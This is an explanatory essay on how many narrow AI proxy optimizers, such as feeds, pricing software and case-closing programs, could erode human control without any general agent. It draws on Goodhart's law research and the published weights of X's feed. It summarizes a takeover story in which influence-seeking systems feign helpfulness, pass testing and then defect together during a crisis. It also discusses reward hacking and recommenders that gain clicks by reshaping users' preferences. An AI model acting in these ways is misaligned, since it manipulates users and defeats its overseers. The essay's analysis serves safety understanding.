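# Loss of control through narrow proxy optimizers, without a general agent

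## What is the scenario, and how does it differ from a takeover by one powerful AI?

In a loss of control through narrow proxy optimizers, many limited AI systems could each increase a number that is easy to record, such as clicks or profit, and together move society away from what its members want. None of the systems plans this or seeks power. In the better-known takeover scenario, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, and most stories about it involve a single, very capable machine. With narrow systems, people lose the ability to set and reach goals for their society, and possibly nothing else gains that ability. Some parts of the scenario with narrow systems already exist in social media feeds and automated pricing, but the rest is conjecture.

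In a hypothetical city a few years from now, a feed picks what residents read and watch, and its developers train it to maximize minutes on screen. Software sets rents and grocery prices, and its owners score it on profit margin. The benefits office uses a program scored on how many cases it closes, and the police use one scored on how far complaints fall. Cases close faster when the form is long enough that some claimants give up, so the form gets longer. Complaints fall after the complaint page moves three clicks deeper into the website. Quarrels about the benefits office hold people's attention, so the feed shows more of them. The mayor's dashboard shows every system doing well by its own measure. Many residents feel that the city works worse than it used to, but they have no culprit to vote out or shut down, because no program in the city has a plan that goes beyond its own score.

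### Narrow and general, tool and agent, proxy and optimizer

A narrow system does one kind of job and cannot apply its skill to unrelated ones. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, lists ranking web search results and playing chess among its examples of narrow AI. General-purpose AI can do a variety of tasks, so the same chatbot can draft a letter and find a bug in a spreadsheet.

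An AI agent carries out a task itself, whereas a tool leaves the action to its user. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" and used Google Maps as his example. The software works out a route and shows it to the user, who still does the driving, as the entry *Tool AI* on the forum LessWrong explains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" only for an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through several uncertain steps, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An assistant is an agent in this sense if, when told to "arrange my trip to Lisbon", it books the flight, writes to the hotel and starts again when the flight sells out.

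Whether an AI system is narrow or general is a separate question from whether it is a tool or an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists four dimensions of agency: generality, autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (the power to affect the world) and goal complexity. One of its examples is Waymo's driverless car, which acts in traffic without a human driver but can only drive. Takeover scenarios usually require a general agent, which combines broad skill with planning of its own.

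A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed, falls between a tool and an agent. Google Maps suggests a route that the driver can accept or reject, whereas a recommender system puts the next post on the screen without anyone approving it, millions of times a day. It therefore takes actions, but it doesn't need to plan them. Much of the later argument is about what such systems can do.

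A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of a goal that is harder to measure, such as exam results in place of learning, or watch time in place of benefit to the viewer. An optimizer is any system or process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure, and it need not be intelligent. A shop is running an optimizer when it tests two email subject lines on random halves of its mailing list and keeps the one that more people open, even if nobody there knows why that one did better.

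### Christiano's story: "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He sets aside the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, and offers two other stories, the first titled "You get what you measure". Both describe what happens if people fail at "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the stories are not forecasts of the most likely future.

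Someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or can build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search it for whatever makes him choose Alice. Either method works for any goal that gives a clear result within a short time. But trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants. The consequences of the vote may take years to appear, and even then no measurement can show whether Bob got the society he hoped for. The helper has to understand the question and know why a given piece of advice would lead to a good outcome. Data still helps, but interpreting it requires understanding the problem.

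Christiano lists several more pairs with the same structure:

- reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty, or increasing what they know
- improving the life satisfaction they report, or helping them live a good life
- reducing reported crimes, or preventing crime
- increasing their wealth on paper, or increasing their real control over resources

The first item in each pair is already easier to pursue, and institutions lean toward it. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whichever ones raise the score, which works far better for the first item than for the second. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want strongly influence where society goes. In the scenario, their influence shrinks relative to that of reasoning refined by trial and error, until easily measured goals determine where it goes.

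People try to use the new power by building proxies for what they care about. Christiano follows four institutions to the point where improving the proxy no longer advances the goal.

| Institution | Proxy | Where the story ends |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit, standing in for value to consumers | Manipulated customers, captured regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors | Growing holdings, and the impression of changing the world with them | Advisers who persuade them of an impact they never had |
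| Law enforcement | Few complaints and a high reported sense of security | False security, concealed failures, complaints stifled, citizens under coercion |
| Legislation | The appearance of solving problems and helping constituents | A public that can no longer perceive the problems, and ever more convincing accounts of where the world is going |

The essay offers little evidence for these bold claims beyond the logic of the Bob example. How plausible they are depends on how much influence each system can exert and whether anyone counteracts it.

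For a while, people notice when a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and forbid the worst abuses. In the imaginary city, the council finds out about the buried complaint page and adds a yearly survey of residents to the police score. That works until the software finds an easy way to raise survey answers, perhaps by sending reassuring messages the week before, and the council has to patch the score again. In Christiano's account, the whole system eventually becomes too complicated for people to work out the repairs by reasoning. They leave the repairs to trial and error too, and that process needs its own easily measured target. In the last stage, the combined effect of millions of optimizers, each pursuing something simple, works against large attempts at reform.

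The scenario has no moment of crisis. Much of the public senses that something is wrong, and reform movements arise, but they are poorly directed. A country that really slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated people stay divided, for fairly good reasons. People are getting richer for a time, and what is happening looks a lot like corporate lobbying or official self-dealing, which societies have lived with for centuries. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Human values still have some influence, but they are one force among many and not an especially strong one.

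The first story also does not depend on machines that kill people. In the comments, Christiano suggested that developers could probably train systems to avoid any action that would look unacceptable on video. After things had gone wrong, the videos would still look fine, and recognizing the problem would require understanding complicated facts that were by then beyond human comprehension.

Clarke (2020) argues in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that, because AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in this first story, it amounts to a permanent catastrophe only if society gets stuck with the bad proxies. Clarke adds that the essay gives little explanation of why society would get stuck or how bad life would be if it did.

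Christiano's second story is much closer to a takeover. Training keeps whichever systems score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because good performance gains it influence. Training may therefore produce such systems by accident, and testing may fail to catch them. They behave helpfully as long as this helps them gain influence. Then, during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them stop cooperating at about the same time, and people cannot recover. The systems in the first story cause harm by pursuing the flawed measures people gave them, while those in the second pursue something else and hide this by scoring well. Christiano sees no sharp distinction between the two stories and expects them to mix. He also conceded in the comments that the first story reads as slower than he meant it. The whole drift might seem brief to an onlooker,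 and he expected a takeover by robots to follow it, perhaps after about a year.

### An earlier version, and the narrow reading

The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a related ending in 2016 in *Ascended Economy?*, a post he describes as inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent uses one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running algorithm. Each replacement is good for profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the customers become trucking firms that haul raw materials for other automated firms. The economy keeps growing, but hardly any of the growth benefits people.

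Alexander concedes that companies are created to sell to people, or to other companies that sell to people, so a closed loop (a steelmaker that sells only to a maker of mining robots, which sells only to the steelmaker) could form only by accident. He thinks small errors adding up across many firms are a more likely danger. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer serves the next one slightly wrong, the total error could be large. In his one real example of an accidental loop, a small one, two bidding algorithms reacted to each other and drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He does not expect the future to look like this, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before such an economy had time to grow.

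Unlike the pricing programs in that anecdote, the machines in the main stories are not narrow. Alexander's company is run by a superintelligent executive. When the researcher Richard Ngo read Christiano's first story as being about narrow systems and objected, Christiano replied that he had drawn no such distinction, and he confirmed that the systems in both stories have a detailed understanding of the world. Christiano did not intend the version in which narrow systems alone cause the loss of control, so it has to be argued for without appeal to his authority.

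The scenario is still worth testing, partly because its ingredients are ordinary products. A commenter on Clarke's post gave the examples of choosing posts for a Facebook feed and updating prices at Walmart, where any better-behaved system would have to compete with one tuned to maximize time spent or profit. The answer also affects what people should do, because if narrow systems are enough to cause a loss of control, a world that refused to build general agents, or caught every scheming one, would still be at risk.

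Research on loss of control often focuses on other scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that control could be lost without any power-seeking by the AI, but leaves that case out of scope. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closer to the narrow scenario. It argues that people can lose degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. But it also distinguishes levels of control, and losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a person can spend an evening scrolling through a feed without meaning to, while their society still governs itself well.

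The argument from the lost evening to the lost society has five steps, and all of them have to hold. If each step had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be about one in three. The steps are surely not independent, since stronger optimization would make several of them more likely at once, but the argument could still fail at any of them.

1. Proxies diverge from goals. Pushing hard on the number has to damage the thing it stood for, and by more than a little.
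2. The systems affect people. A feed that only serves tastes its users already have is a weak force. It has to change what they want, believe or do.
3. The effects add up. Millions of systems that chase different numbers might pull in different directions and mostly cancel out.
4. Narrow systems suffice. Software that earns its score on today's clicks would have to move the long-run future, with no general agent anywhere in the chain.
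5. Correction fails. Voters, regulators, competitors and the engineers themselves would all have to miss the drift, or see it and be unable to stop it.

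## Why does optimizing a measurable proxy damage the goal behind it?

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people are under pressure to improve it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how much harm follows. A company that hires by exam score will take on some people who were merely lucky, but it may still end up with better staff than if it had hired at random. The loss-of-control scenario requires proxies that make things much worse when optimized.

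### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional form comes from error in the score, so it affects any inexact measure. Suppose a feed predicts how long a viewer will watch each video and shows the one with the highest prediction. That video is probably a good match, but its predicted watch time is probably also too high.

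In the extremal form, optimization leaves the conditions in which the proxy used to work. Among people who watch for ten minutes to an hour in an evening, those who watch longer may well enjoy themselves more, but this is poor evidence that somebody in their sixth hour is enjoying it. The original estimate may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, or the world may behave differently past some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, adds that weak optimization may give no sign of the coming failure. An A/B test of small changes could therefore look fine up to the threshold.

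Causal failures happen when someone changes the proxy without changing what used to produce it. The best workers in a call center may have the shortest calls because they know the answers. If the manager orders everyone to finish within four minutes, calls get shorter but problems go unsolved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the models that grade chatbot answers during training, gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to reward length, and selecting for high grades then produces longer answers that are no better.

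In the adversarial form, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the bounty. On a feed that ranks videos by comments, a video maker can mispronounce a name on purpose so that viewers comment to correct it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form doesn't feel like what Goodhart was describing. The second objection has some force, because optimizing a noisy proxy can keep improving results on the goal indefinitely.

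### When the proxy is the goal plus noise

Suppose a feed can choose from 1,000 posts. Their true value to the viewer follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each post's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The feed shows the post with the highest score.

The winning post scores about 4.6 on average. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score, and the post's true value is about 2.3. This is less than the 3.2 the viewer would get if the measure were perfect, but much more than the 0 expected from a random post. Searching through a million posts would raise the true value to about 3.4.

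Now suppose the score is exactly right for 999 posts in every 1,000, and the remaining one gets a hugely inflated score, perhaps because bots clicked on it. The inflated scores range from thousands to billions and are unrelated to true value. If the pool contains any such posts, the one with the largest error has the highest score, and its true value is 0 on average.

| Posts searched | Winner's true value, bell-curve error | Winner's true value, rare huge errors |
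|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The measure with rare huge errors is better for a small search but useless for a large one. Its errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about selecting options by a proxy score. It models the score as true value plus independent error and keeps only the options that score above a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the kept options back to the average for all options. If the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit,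 the average true value of the kept options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, explains the difference by how a very high total of value and error is most likely to arise. Under bell curves, a moderately high value plus a moderately high error is much more likely than an extreme amount of either. With heavy tails, nearly all of the total usually comes from one extreme component, which will be the error if errors have the heavier tail.

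One reader of the post objected to the word "catastrophic" because a result no better than not optimizing at all is only a return to the starting point. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing a skill completely. The objection matters for the narrow scenario because independent error can waste the whole effort of a search but cannot make the winner worse than average. The winner can be worse than average only if the errors are related to the goal or the search uses up something the goal needs.

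### When errors favor bad options

A proxy's errors are often related to the goal. If the posts with inflated scores in the table were also harmful, with a true value of −3 each, a wide search would end at −3 instead of 0.

Optimizing a proxy can also fail when its errors have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy with bell-curve errors for options whose true value is between −1 and 1, and no error for the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling options, so even very strong selection ends up with a winner whose true value is no higher than 1. If the best options had the same errors, they would win more often, so measuring them more accurately makes the selection worse.

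*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases without assuming that the goal and the proxy's error are independent. In the first, the goal and the error jointly follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Selecting harder on the proxy then keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero among the top options. In the second, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large where the goal is small. Strong selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the thickness of the tail alone is not enough to predict the damage.

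*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a case in which the error comes from the user's reaction to the system. A recommender offers content, represented by a number, over 100 rounds. After each round the user asks for something higher or lower, but the request drifts toward what the user has already seen. The designers' test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction. The best version for the user reached a satisfaction of 56,539, while the version with the highest test score reached 986, less than 2% of that. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard it as compelling evidence about real products. It does show that the version with the highest test score can serve the user badly even when scores and satisfaction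 are well correlated across all versions.

Kwa and colleagues examined two of the models that grade chatbot answers and found mostly thin-tailed scores, which suggests thin-tailed errors. If such errors are independent of true quality, the graders should be safe to optimize. Yet earlier experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality eventually falls as optimization against small graders continues. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of quality, although they allow that the graders in those experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the two they examined.

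### When the score leaves something out

Optimizing a perfectly accurate score can also do harm. Suppose an office divides ten units of staff time between closing cases, which it measures, and treating people well, which it doesn't. Let the total value be ln a + ln b, where a and b are the units spent on each, so each extra unit spent on either adds less value than the one before.

The office starts with a = 1 and b = 9, for a value of 2.2. Rewarding closed cases helps at first. As staff time moves toward them, value rises to 3.2 at an even split, which is the best possible result. A manager who watched only these early months would conclude that the proxy worked. But the score keeps rising past the even split, so optimizing it keeps moving time toward closed cases. At 9 to 1 the value is back to 2.2, at 9.9 to 0.1 it is about 0, and at 9.99 to 0.01 it is −2.3. As a goes from 9 to 9.99, the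 measured good grows by 11% and total value falls by 4.5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this kind of loss. People in their model care about several attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes a score that includes only some of them. They assume the following:

- More of any attribute is better, and total value changes without sudden jumps.
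- All the attributes draw on one fixed limit, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- A big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any standard one cares to set. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, are enough for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very far before it reaches a floor.
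- The machine pursues the same score all the way to its limit.

Under these conditions, optimization eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Both results hold regardless of which attributes the designers included or which algorithm they used.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, full optimization raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited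 because the floor of zero is high. In the office, a rule that guaranteed one unit of time for treating people well would likewise keep value from falling below 2.2 as the score rose.

A commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* called the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because in the model every improvement makes something else worse, whereas many real changes help in several ways at once. This criticism is slightly overstated, since a world that starts inside the model's limit can improve in every respect until it reaches the limit. But the limit is fixed, so the model leaves out inventions that let the same resources produce more of both goods. A society that keeps making such inventions could neglect an unmeasured good and still have more of it than before.

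### What decides which case applies

The damage depends partly on how hard the system searches. A shop that compares two email subject lines barely searches, while a feed that picks one post from thousands searches much harder. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a known bound on how far picking the best of n outputs can shift a system from its usual behavior: ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound grows slowly, from 5.9 nats for a thousand options to 12.8 for a million. But the chance of finding a rare flaw rises much faster. If one option in a thousand has the flaw, the chance of finding it is 10% among 100 options and 63% among 1,000, and the search is almost certain to find it among 10,000.

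The point at which more search starts to hurt can be hard to guess in advance. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze a language model that writes n answers to a problem, after which a grader picks one. Suppose that right answers get higher grades on average, but that the grades of wrong answers vary more, and that both follow bell curves. For small n, the higher average makes right answers more likely to win. For large n, the wider spread decides, and the chance of picking a right answer sinks toward zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

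n = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the difference between the two average grades and s is the difference between the two standard deviations. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 answers. With s = 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. A team that tested the second grader with up to 100 answers would have little warning.

Developers can limit how strongly a system optimizes the proxy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on AI models that control robots by choosing among 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. The gain was modest, and how strongly the rule should favor high scores depended on the metric and type of error. Chatbot developers more often penalize a system for straying from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual penalty gives no guarantee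 if errors in the score have heavy tails, because a system can reach an enormous average score by very rarely producing wildly overrated outputs, while hardly straying from its original behavior.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a sufficiently capable optimizer with a fixed score causes catastrophe unless the score carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The same kind of optimizer can improve on the status quo if its capabilities are sufficiently limited. This is somewhat reassuring about narrow systems, since a program that can change only prices has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can do anything.

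The size of possible errors depends partly on the measure. A rating from one to five stars can be wrong by at most four stars, whereas views or profits can be wrong by millions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors when the goal has an upper limit. At a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the example with 1,000 posts and bell-curve errors, by contrast, the viewer still gained at a correlation of only 0.71. Capping the score removes extreme errors, but it can also hide information that matters. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

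Finally, the measured good has to compete with the unmeasured one for something scarce. A feed that gets more use by loading faster takes nothing from its users, but one that gets more use by keeping people up late takes away their sleep. The budget model fits the second feed, and it is the most worrying of the three worked cases because the damage requires no measurement error or bad luck.

### Can people repair the proxy as it fails?

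An obvious objection is that few people keep a proxy unchanged forever. Companies change their scores when the results look bad, and the theorem on omitted attributes does not cover a score that changes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person can intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and either keeps the score, replaces it or switches the machine off. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at once, since the machine could destroy a great deal of something valuable that the score omits for a tiny gain in the score. They therefore assume that the machine reduces an omitted good only to increase a measured one.

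Regular review can then repair the score. If the person bases the score at each review on the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of the scarce resource, total value is certain to rise as long as the world doesn't change too much before the next review. In the office, the person would reward closed cases while a is below 5 and good treatment once it is above 5. If a moves by half a unit between reviews, the office never overshoots the even split by more than half a unit, which lowers value by about 0.01. If a moves by eight units, it can go from 1 to 9 before the next review, and the whole gain is lost. Faster optimization therefore needs more frequent review. If the machine can also keep the omitted attributes unchanged while it works, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable sequence of scores leads to the best possible state.

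The person in this model knows at every review what each attribute is worth, including attributes missing from the score. Real institutions often use a proxy because they lack that knowledge. Occasional audits may be enough if conditions change slowly, but someone has to know what to audit. People must also be free to change the machine's score without being blocked by the machine or by whoever profits from it, which is partly a political matter.

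*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining of the proxy, using small language models. A large grader stood in for human judges, and a much smaller grader, the proxy, learned to imitate it from comparisons between answers. In each round, the researchers trained the language model against the small grader, had the large grader compare the new answers, and retrained the small grader with those comparisons. The mismatch between the two graders shrank over four rounds, especially when the researchers kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. The gains had mostly leveled off after three rounds, and a small mismatch remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original language model worked reliably, but models that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

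These results are somewhat encouraging about repair, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers could reload the original model at any time, and the simulated human preferences were the same in round four as in round one. A feed that people use every day may change what they want, and a survey meant to correct the feed's score would then record the changed preferences.

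## What does a recommender system optimize, and does it gain by changing its users?

A recommender system can get more clicks by finding items that suit its users better, or by changing its users so that they click more on the items it has. Designers usually intend only the first. Whether their system also changes people depends on what they measure, how long they measure it, and how people react to what they see. X (formerly Twitter) is a useful case because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed.

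### How X's feed picks its posts

When somebody opens X, the software first gathers candidate posts, according to the documentation for the May release (X, 2026). It takes posts by accounts the user follows from a store of recent posts. To find posts by other accounts, a model called Phoenix turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then looks for the posts that most closely match the history. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted.

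Phoenix next predicts what this user would do with each remaining post. The documentation lists 15 possible actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, tapping "not interested" and reporting the post. The software combines the predictions into one score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability that the user takes a certain action, and each w is the weight X gives that action. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

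Phoenix scores each post separately, so later steps have to keep the feed varied. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, describes these steps. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and no post falls below 25%. Posts by strangers keep 75%. Another step spreads out similar posts. The ranking narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and 35 of those reach the screen. The 15 spares replace posts that the final safety checks remove.

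The system then uses the user's reactions in two ways. It adds them to the history that Phoenix takes as input, so the feed can respond to a change in the user's interests almost at once, without anyone retraining the model, although a refresh within three minutes may reuse the old candidates. The reactions also become training data for the next version of Phoenix.

### The weights

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its recommendation algorithm's weights, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, reports a weight of 75 for a reply that drew a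 reaction from the post's author.

X's release of August 13, 2026 included the weights then in use, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like still had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply now had 5. Quoting a post or sending it in a private message also had 5, and following the author had 4. Copying the link had 20, the highest positive weight on the list. The negative weights included −31.2 for blocking the author and −58.8 for muting the author.

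The table applies some of these weights to two imaginary posts. The probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Holiday photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| **Score** | | **0.049** | **0.119** |

The provocative claim scores much higher, even though the user is less than a third as likely to like it and four times as likely to tap "not interested". Most of its score comes from replies, which the formula counts the same whether they are angry or friendly.

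X has tried to fix this. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, so the company had boosted predicted replies to friends' posts. In the August code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 if the post is an original by someone who follows the user back. This would raise the holiday photo's score to 0.124 if a friend had posted it, while the provocative claim's score would fall to 0.089 if it came from a stranger. Bier said that ragebait had dropped by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter saw no such drop in their own feed.

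Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action. Social Media Today instead described the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of -234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. X's developers added a note explaining the weights the day after the release, and pointed out that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, predicted reports would subtract less than half as much as predicted likes add.

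The August 2026 formula also counts passive behavior. It adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. The 2023 formula seemed to ignore how long people pause on a post, which pleased Narayanan because people often stare at trashy content they would never share.

### Retraining, A/B tests and reinforcement learning

Companies can improve a feed by retraining its predictors, testing versions against each other, or training it on rewards that arrive over a long period.

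Developers retrain the model to predict more accurately, adjusting it until its probabilities fit records of what users saw and did. The training rewards only accuracy. Clicks go up because the ranking puts the posts with the highest predicted probabilities on top. Training also treats every recorded reaction as fixed, so if yesterday's feed made a user easier to predict, today's training doesn't reward the model for causing that change.

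An A/B test compares whole versions of the product. Developers might give replies a weight of 5 in one version and 6 in another, show the versions to random groups of users for two weeks, and keep the one with the better result. The result can be anything the company records, such as time spent, advertising income or the share of users who come back. Developers can therefore end up keeping a version because of effects that are not in the scoring formula, including changes in the users themselves.

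Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase the total reward from a series of actions. If developers reward a feed for clicks over a month, a recommendation on the first day gets credit for clicks it leads to in the third week. Developers choose the horizon, which is how far ahead consequences count.

X clearly uses predictors trained on past behavior, and its August release included the code that trains and runs Phoenix in the live product. It also runs experiments, since some settings in the code vary between experimental groups. The weights keep changing as well. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026 based on an AI-assisted reading of each release, gives this history for the "not interested" weight:

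| Date in 2026 | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5% |

Two steps of exactly 10% followed by smaller ones suggest that people were adjusting the weight and watching the results, although we can't tell from the numbers what X was measuring. The weight of "not interested" grew, but the weight of a like grew by a larger proportion over the same period, from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" therefore counted for about 86 likes in August and 79 in December.

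The evidence for long-horizon reinforcement learning is older. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) described it as a growing trend and cited work at YouTube and Meta that had brought significant gains in practice. But the platform research it cites goes no further than 2022, and X's documentation from May 2026 describes predictions about single posts, with no total over future weeks. X's August code includes an optional method for learning which little-seen posts people like, but it is off by default, and learning what people like is a different task from planning for their later behavior. Retraining and A/B tests are therefore much better documented for 2025 and 2026 than long-horizon reinforcement learning.

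### How changing a user can pay

Suppose a feed can show neutral items that earn 0.5 clicks a day, or worse items that earn only 0.4. After two days of the worse items, the user's tastes change, and from then on the feed can show items that earn 0.9 clicks a day. The worse items might be posts about a quarrel that the user finds boring until they start to care who wins.

| Clicks by the end of | Neutral items | Worse items first |
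|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Day 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Day 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Day 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

A learner scored on one day's clicks stays with the neutral items because they get 0.5 clicks, compared with 0.4 for the items that change the user. Over ten days, changing the user gets 8 clicks instead of 5, so a learner scored on the ten-day total does that. Three days is long enough for changing the user to get more clicks. If the learner instead counts clicks indefinitely, weighting each day's at a fixed fraction of the previous day's, changing the user scores higher whenever that fraction is above about 0.45, so even a learner that values tomorrow's clicks half as much as today's would do it.

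The score does not measure whether the change in the user is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that, with engagement measures in general, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

Companies have reason to optimize a feed over a longer period, because one scored only on today's clicks may fill up with misleading headlines that make people leave next month. Rewarding the recommender when users return can correct this, but the same reward can favor a feed that makes people return by changing what they want.

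### Selection without planning

A/B tests can favor changing users' interests in ways that increase total clicks, even if every part of the feed is optimized only for the next click. Suppose engineers release a version that shows new users more posts about quarrels during their first two days, without intending to change anyone. After those two days, the ordinary predictor detects a strong new interest, and the feed serves it. If the engineers compare the versions after ten days, the new one has 8 clicks per user and the old one has 5, so they keep the new one. They would have rejected it if they had stopped the test after two days.

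Most users need not change for this to happen. Suppose those who don't change put up with two days of worse items, lose 0.2 clicks each, and go back to the neutral ones. The new version still gets more clicks overall if it changes more than one user in 16. If it changes one in ten, it earns an average of 0.12 extra clicks per user over ten days, a gain of about 2%. A test with several thousand people in each group could detect that gain. The change would look like a routine improvement, even though one user in ten now had markedly different tastes and everyone else had seen a slightly worse feed.

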